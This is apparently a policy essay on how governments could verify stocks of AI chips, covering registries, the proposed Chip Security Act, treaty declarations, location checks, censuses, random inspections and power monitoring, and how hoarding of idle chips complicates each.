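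Suppose a company owns 10,000 H100s, and 2,500 of them spend 90 days in storage. That is 5.4 million chip-hours, enough to perform about 7.8 × 10^24 operations, which is most of the way to the EU threshold. Purchase records show only that the company had the chips, so to account for all its computing capacity, it would have to prove that the stored chips were switched off.

### Chip registries

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international oversight, seven of which include a registry of chip locations. Such a registry starts with the number of chips produced, which hoarding does not distort, but it then has to record every move and sale.

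Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe one of the most detailed versions of a chip registry. They would register chip factories, chipmaking machines and data centres as well as chips, and carry out random inspections of all of them. The registry is meant partly to detect stockpiles. They argue that oversight could work without a registry only if every chip had a perfectly tamper-proof device that blocked forbidden uses, which they think is very unlikely at first.

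The closest thing to a registry in US law is the proposed Chip Security Act, which Faisal reports would oblige the Commerce Department to make exporters of advanced AI chips either track the chips' locations or monitor inventories of them. On 3 December 2026, Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relayed a Politico report that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee had backed a group of chip bills for the first time. According to Faisal, he was the last lawmaker whose approval Congress needed before adding them to the annual defence bill. Neither the defence bill nor the chip measures had become law by 4 December.

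The Chip Security Act would produce only a partial registry, because it covers exports and most AI chips are in the United States. A House committee's March 2026 version would also have given the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the tracking requirement (Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). Most new chips exported in that year could therefore go untracked.

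Hoarding does little harm to a registry of new chips, because a stored chip has a serial number and tends to stay where it is. But the registry has to record both owner and location, because they can change separately. Amazon still owns the racks it moves to an intermediate warehouse, but if it sells chips to a separate company and rents them back, the owner changes while the chips stay in place. The registry also needs to cover stocks of high-bandwidth memory if its users want to predict how many chips will exist next year.

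Chips sold before the registry opens are the main difficulty. The defenders' argument about factories doesn't apply to them, so a registry's value in its first few years depends on how well governments can count the existing stock.

### Declarations under an international agreement

The argument against hardware-based oversight is most convincing when rivals have to verify each other's chip stocks. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted an agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. They accept that the political will for it doesn't yet exist.

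At the speed assumed earlier, 16 H100-equivalents would need about five years to perform 10^24 operations, and 320 would need about 90 days. The world has roughly 150,000 times that many, so no estimate based on sales could detect 320 H100-equivalents. The third premise is therefore true by a huge margin.

The first premise is weaker, because the draft combines supply-chain tracking with mandatory reporting, intelligence gathering, power monitoring, whistleblowers and challenge inspections (visits to suspected sites), rather than relying on sales data alone. These methods are used to find particular chips and sites, so they don't require an exact world total.

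Hoarding still does harm in two ways. First, a country that has stored chips for fear of a shortage looks like it is preparing to cheat. If it declared five million chips with one million idle, its rivals would want proof that the idle chips were off and would stay off. Second, as Barnett warns, the agreement would give states a reason to stockpile before it began. These states would be hoarding to escape the count, so they would be the least likely to declare their stocks.

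Barnett adds that governments may refuse to open military data centres to inspectors. The United States and the Soviet Union set a precedent for overcoming this when they accepted intrusive monitoring of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep mistrust, but inspectors could overlook a few hundred chips far more easily than a missile silo.

A less strict agreement would be much easier to verify. With a limit of 10^26 operations, inspectors would be looking for about 32,000 H100-equivalents instead of 320, and satellites would have a good chance of finding a site that large. Aarne and Petrie think governments could reduce unaccounted compute to a level comparable with other marginal sources, such as gaming chips. That might be enough for an agreement about the largest models, but not for the draft by Scher and colleagues, because a few hundred chips could break its limit.

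### Location and usage checks built into chips

In ping-based verification, the leading design for a location check, a server at a known place sends a message to the chip and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within a millisecond can be at most 150 kilometres away. Processing and indirect cable routes slow the reply and make the estimate less precise. *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (Voltgrid News, 2026) reports that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best. This is usually enough to tell which country a chip is in, but not whether it is in a data centre or a nearby warehouse.

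The technology is close to wide use. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that on 30 November Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the United States to use its free tracking software. Voltgrid News reports that Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement and that the tool covers 100,000 GPUs. That is about 0.6% of the AI chips that JPMorgan expected the industry to ship in 2026.

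Companies disagree publicly about whether a legal requirement to track chips is practical. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking rules in the Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said in an interview that Nvidia's representatives had told him they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia, which belongs to the association, did not confirm this, but its decision to impose tracking on its own customers makes Foster's account easier to believe.

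CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, is more cautious about location checks. It concludes that they would produce useful leads on smuggling at a significant but manageable cost. However, it also concludes that they have serious shortcomings that have received too little attention.

Hoarding adds to these problems because a chip without power can't answer a ping. Suppose a country has imported 100,000 chips. Companies have 20,000 of them in storage, and another 1,000 have disappeared and no longer respond. The regulator sees 21,000 chips that don't respond, more than 95% of which are just in storage. If 8% to 38% of chips are idle, as estimated earlier, investigators could waste most of their time checking warehouses.

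CSET recommends physical inspections to follow up leads, and a single body that tracks where each chip is supposed to be, even after the chip changes hands several times. If that body's records include warehouses and inspectors check them, the regulator can remove the 20,000 stored chips from its list and concentrate on the 1,000. An incomplete record of stored chips therefore harms location checks more than an incorrect world total does.

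Usage checks count the operations a chip performs. They handle hoarding better, because a meter on a stored chip should correctly read zero, but they are much further from ready. Ansari notes that H100s already have counters for operations and power, but these were designed for finding faults and are not protected against tampering. An estimate Ansari cites is that secure meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. Chips already in storage would mostly lack them.

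### Repairs from supply chain management

In 1997, Lee and colleagues recommended remedies meant to help suppliers, not governments. Three of them could improve data about AI chips, but not all three would do so where oversight needs it.

The first repair is for buyers to share data on their stocks and their sales to final customers. A cloud company, for example, would tell Nvidia how many chips it has in storage, how many it has installed, and how much time on them customers have rented. Nvidia could then tell whether orders were surging because customers were using more chips or because buyers feared a shortage. The drawback is that the company would reveal commercial secrets to Nvidia, which also supplies its rivals and would know which companies were short of chips and which had too many.

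Nvidia already has enough bargaining power to demand some of this. Faisal cites a report by The Information that Nvidia requires neoclouds to hand over lists of their customers and each customer's needs before it allocates them chips. Nvidia's tracking software can also support US government audits. But Nvidia, which profits from selling chips, receives the data first. These demands also apply to neoclouds, while the largest known stock of idle chips belongs to Amazon.

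Another remedy is to allocate scarce chips by past use. Rewarding past purchases may encourage customers to buy chips they can't install, but if suppliers count only running chips, stored ones don't increase a customer's allocation. If two companies run 200 and 100 chips and the supplier has 300 to divide, they would receive 200 and 100, however many they had in storage. This would reduce both phantom orders and hoarding. It would also favour established companies over new ones and tempt customers to keep chips running on useless work, which would make the number of running chips a worse measure of real demand.

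Limits on cancellation are the simplest repair to adopt, and Nvidia could introduce them through deposits or binding forecasts. They curb phantom orders much more than hoarding. A regulator would get more accurate delivery forecasts, but might have more idle chips to inspect if a shortage ended suddenly and buyers couldn't cancel.

Nvidia reportedly has a more direct remedy for hoarding. According to Faisal, it can take chips back from a neocloud if the data centre they were meant for falls behind schedule. This should move chips from warehouses into use, but it also gives customers a reason to hide delays. A regulator who relied on delivery records would also need to know about every chip Nvidia reclaimed. Nvidia has not published the terms, so it's hard to say how often it would use this power.

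For oversight, the most valuable of these remedies is the sharing of data on stored and installed chips.

### A census of existing chips

A census would address the critics' strongest point, that nobody has a full record of chips already sold. Aarne and Petrie suggest basing it on chipmakers' records and any existing government registries. They expect it to cover almost all AI chips fairly easily, because a few multinational companies hold most of them in a limited number of large data centres and already keep records for export controls.

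Barnett is more worried about the chips a census would miss, and the numbers are consistent with both views. If the companies that Epoch AI can name declared their chips accurately, a census would immediately cover about 78% of the stock. The other 4.5 million H100-equivalents belong to Chinese companies, smaller cloud firms and unknown buyers, and covering each further percentage point would probably take more work than the last.

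A census would be much more reliable if suppliers and buyers both had to report, so that officials could keep a material balance for chips. If a supplier reports shipping 650 chips to a company and the company declares 600, officials know that 50 are in transit, missing or misreported. Using production records instead of revenue would also remove the errors that come from guessing prices.

Officials should ask owners for separate counts of the chips they hold and the chips they are running, why the two differ, and when they expect to close any gap. Barnett recommends mandatory reporting of hardware stockpiles as part of a wider set of transparency rules. Reporting should be mandatory and cover every AI chip because, in the voluntary chip survey of 2021, companies with large stocks had good reason not to answer, and the questions covered only the scarcest products.

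Secrecy is likely to be the main objection, as it was then. A company's idle stock reveals which of its projects are late, and its total stock may reveal its plans. Governments could limit the harm by publishing only national totals and keeping company figures confidential. This would probably satisfy many firms, but a rival state would still want evidence that the totals were true. Even Aarne and Petrie accept that a census could hardly prove that no secret government data centre exists.

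Announcing a census could also lead buyers to stock up before the count, if they expect limits to follow or hope that chips acquired earlier will be exempt. With six months' notice, buyers who raised their purchases by half would add three months' supply to their stocks.

The damage would be smaller than in a rush before an export ban, because factories can't suddenly produce many more chips. Extra chips for one buyer would mostly mean fewer for another. A government could track where the chips went by requiring suppliers to record every shipment from the day of the announcement. It could also ask buyers how many chips they held on a date that had already passed, and offer no exemption for earlier purchases. None of this would help with chips that smugglers had already moved, or with a state that had been preparing for years.

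### Inspecting a sample

Inspectors wouldn't have to check every chip. If a share q of the chips on a register is missing and inspectors choose n chips at random, then

chance of finding at least one missing = 1 − (1 − q)^n

Aarne and Petrie apply the same reasoning to tests for tampering. If someone had compromised 1,000 chips, inspectors who tested one chip in every thousand would have a 63% chance of catching at least one compromised chip.

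A small random sample can reveal a very small loss. Suppose a register listed the whole world stock as 50 million identical chips, and 32,000 of them, or 0.06%, weren't where they should be. A random sample of about 4,700 chips would have a 95% chance of including at least one of the missing ones. Sales estimates could never detect so small a discrepancy, so sampling is the best answer to the third premise, at least for registered chips.

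In practice, the records would contain honest mistakes. If one entry in a thousand was wrong, the same sample would produce about five false alarms and three genuine ones. Inspectors would need to investigate all eight, and take a larger sample to be confident that any chips were missing. Good records of stored chips would reduce the false alarms, because inspectors would no longer mistake a rack stored in another warehouse for a missing one.

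Inspections also have to be unpredictable. Rehman, who disclaims legal expertise, points out that the committee version of the Chip Security Act allows "periodic" audits or inventories, which needn't be random or at short notice. The criticism is fair, because the formula assumes that nobody knows in advance which chips inspectors will choose.

Inspections of exported chips could begin soon. Avellar, in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, lists checks that policymakers could put in place within about a year. Inspections require inspectors and travel, cause disruption, and risk revealing commercial or military secrets to visitors. Sampling from the register can't find chips that were never on it, so it can supplement a census but not replace one.

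### Comparing chips with power

Inspectors can check the number of running chips without relying on sales records by measuring a site's electricity use. Suppose a company declares 100,000 H100s, with 60,000 running and 40,000 in storage. At 1.25 kilowatts each, the running chips should draw 75 megawatts. If the site draws 100 megawatts, the extra 25 could power 20,000 of the supposedly stored chips. Cooling or ordinary servers could also account for the extra power, so the discrepancy justifies a visit but doesn't prove the declaration false.

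The comparison is less exact when a company owns several kinds of chip. It also can't distinguish AI work from other large computing jobs, which draw power in similar ways. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would raise a false alarm. Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips could keep logs of when they were on and off, which the owner would have to explain at an inspection. These logs would distinguish a stored chip from a busy one, but they require secure hardware that older chips don't have.

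The cost of inspections depends mostly on the size of the smallest site that must be covered. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide with more than 10 megawatts, though this is probably an undercount. A well-funded international body could plausibly visit all of them. The estimate for sites above 0.1 megawatts is 10,000 to 30,000, and these use about as much power as many ordinary businesses.

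Regular power readings would also help with the critics' worry about reserves. Starting up thousands of chips increases electricity use unless the owner switches off older ones at the same time. A government that fears a sudden expansion might therefore learn more from monthly power readings at large sites than from a yearly count of chips, if it also had records of which chips the owner had replaced.
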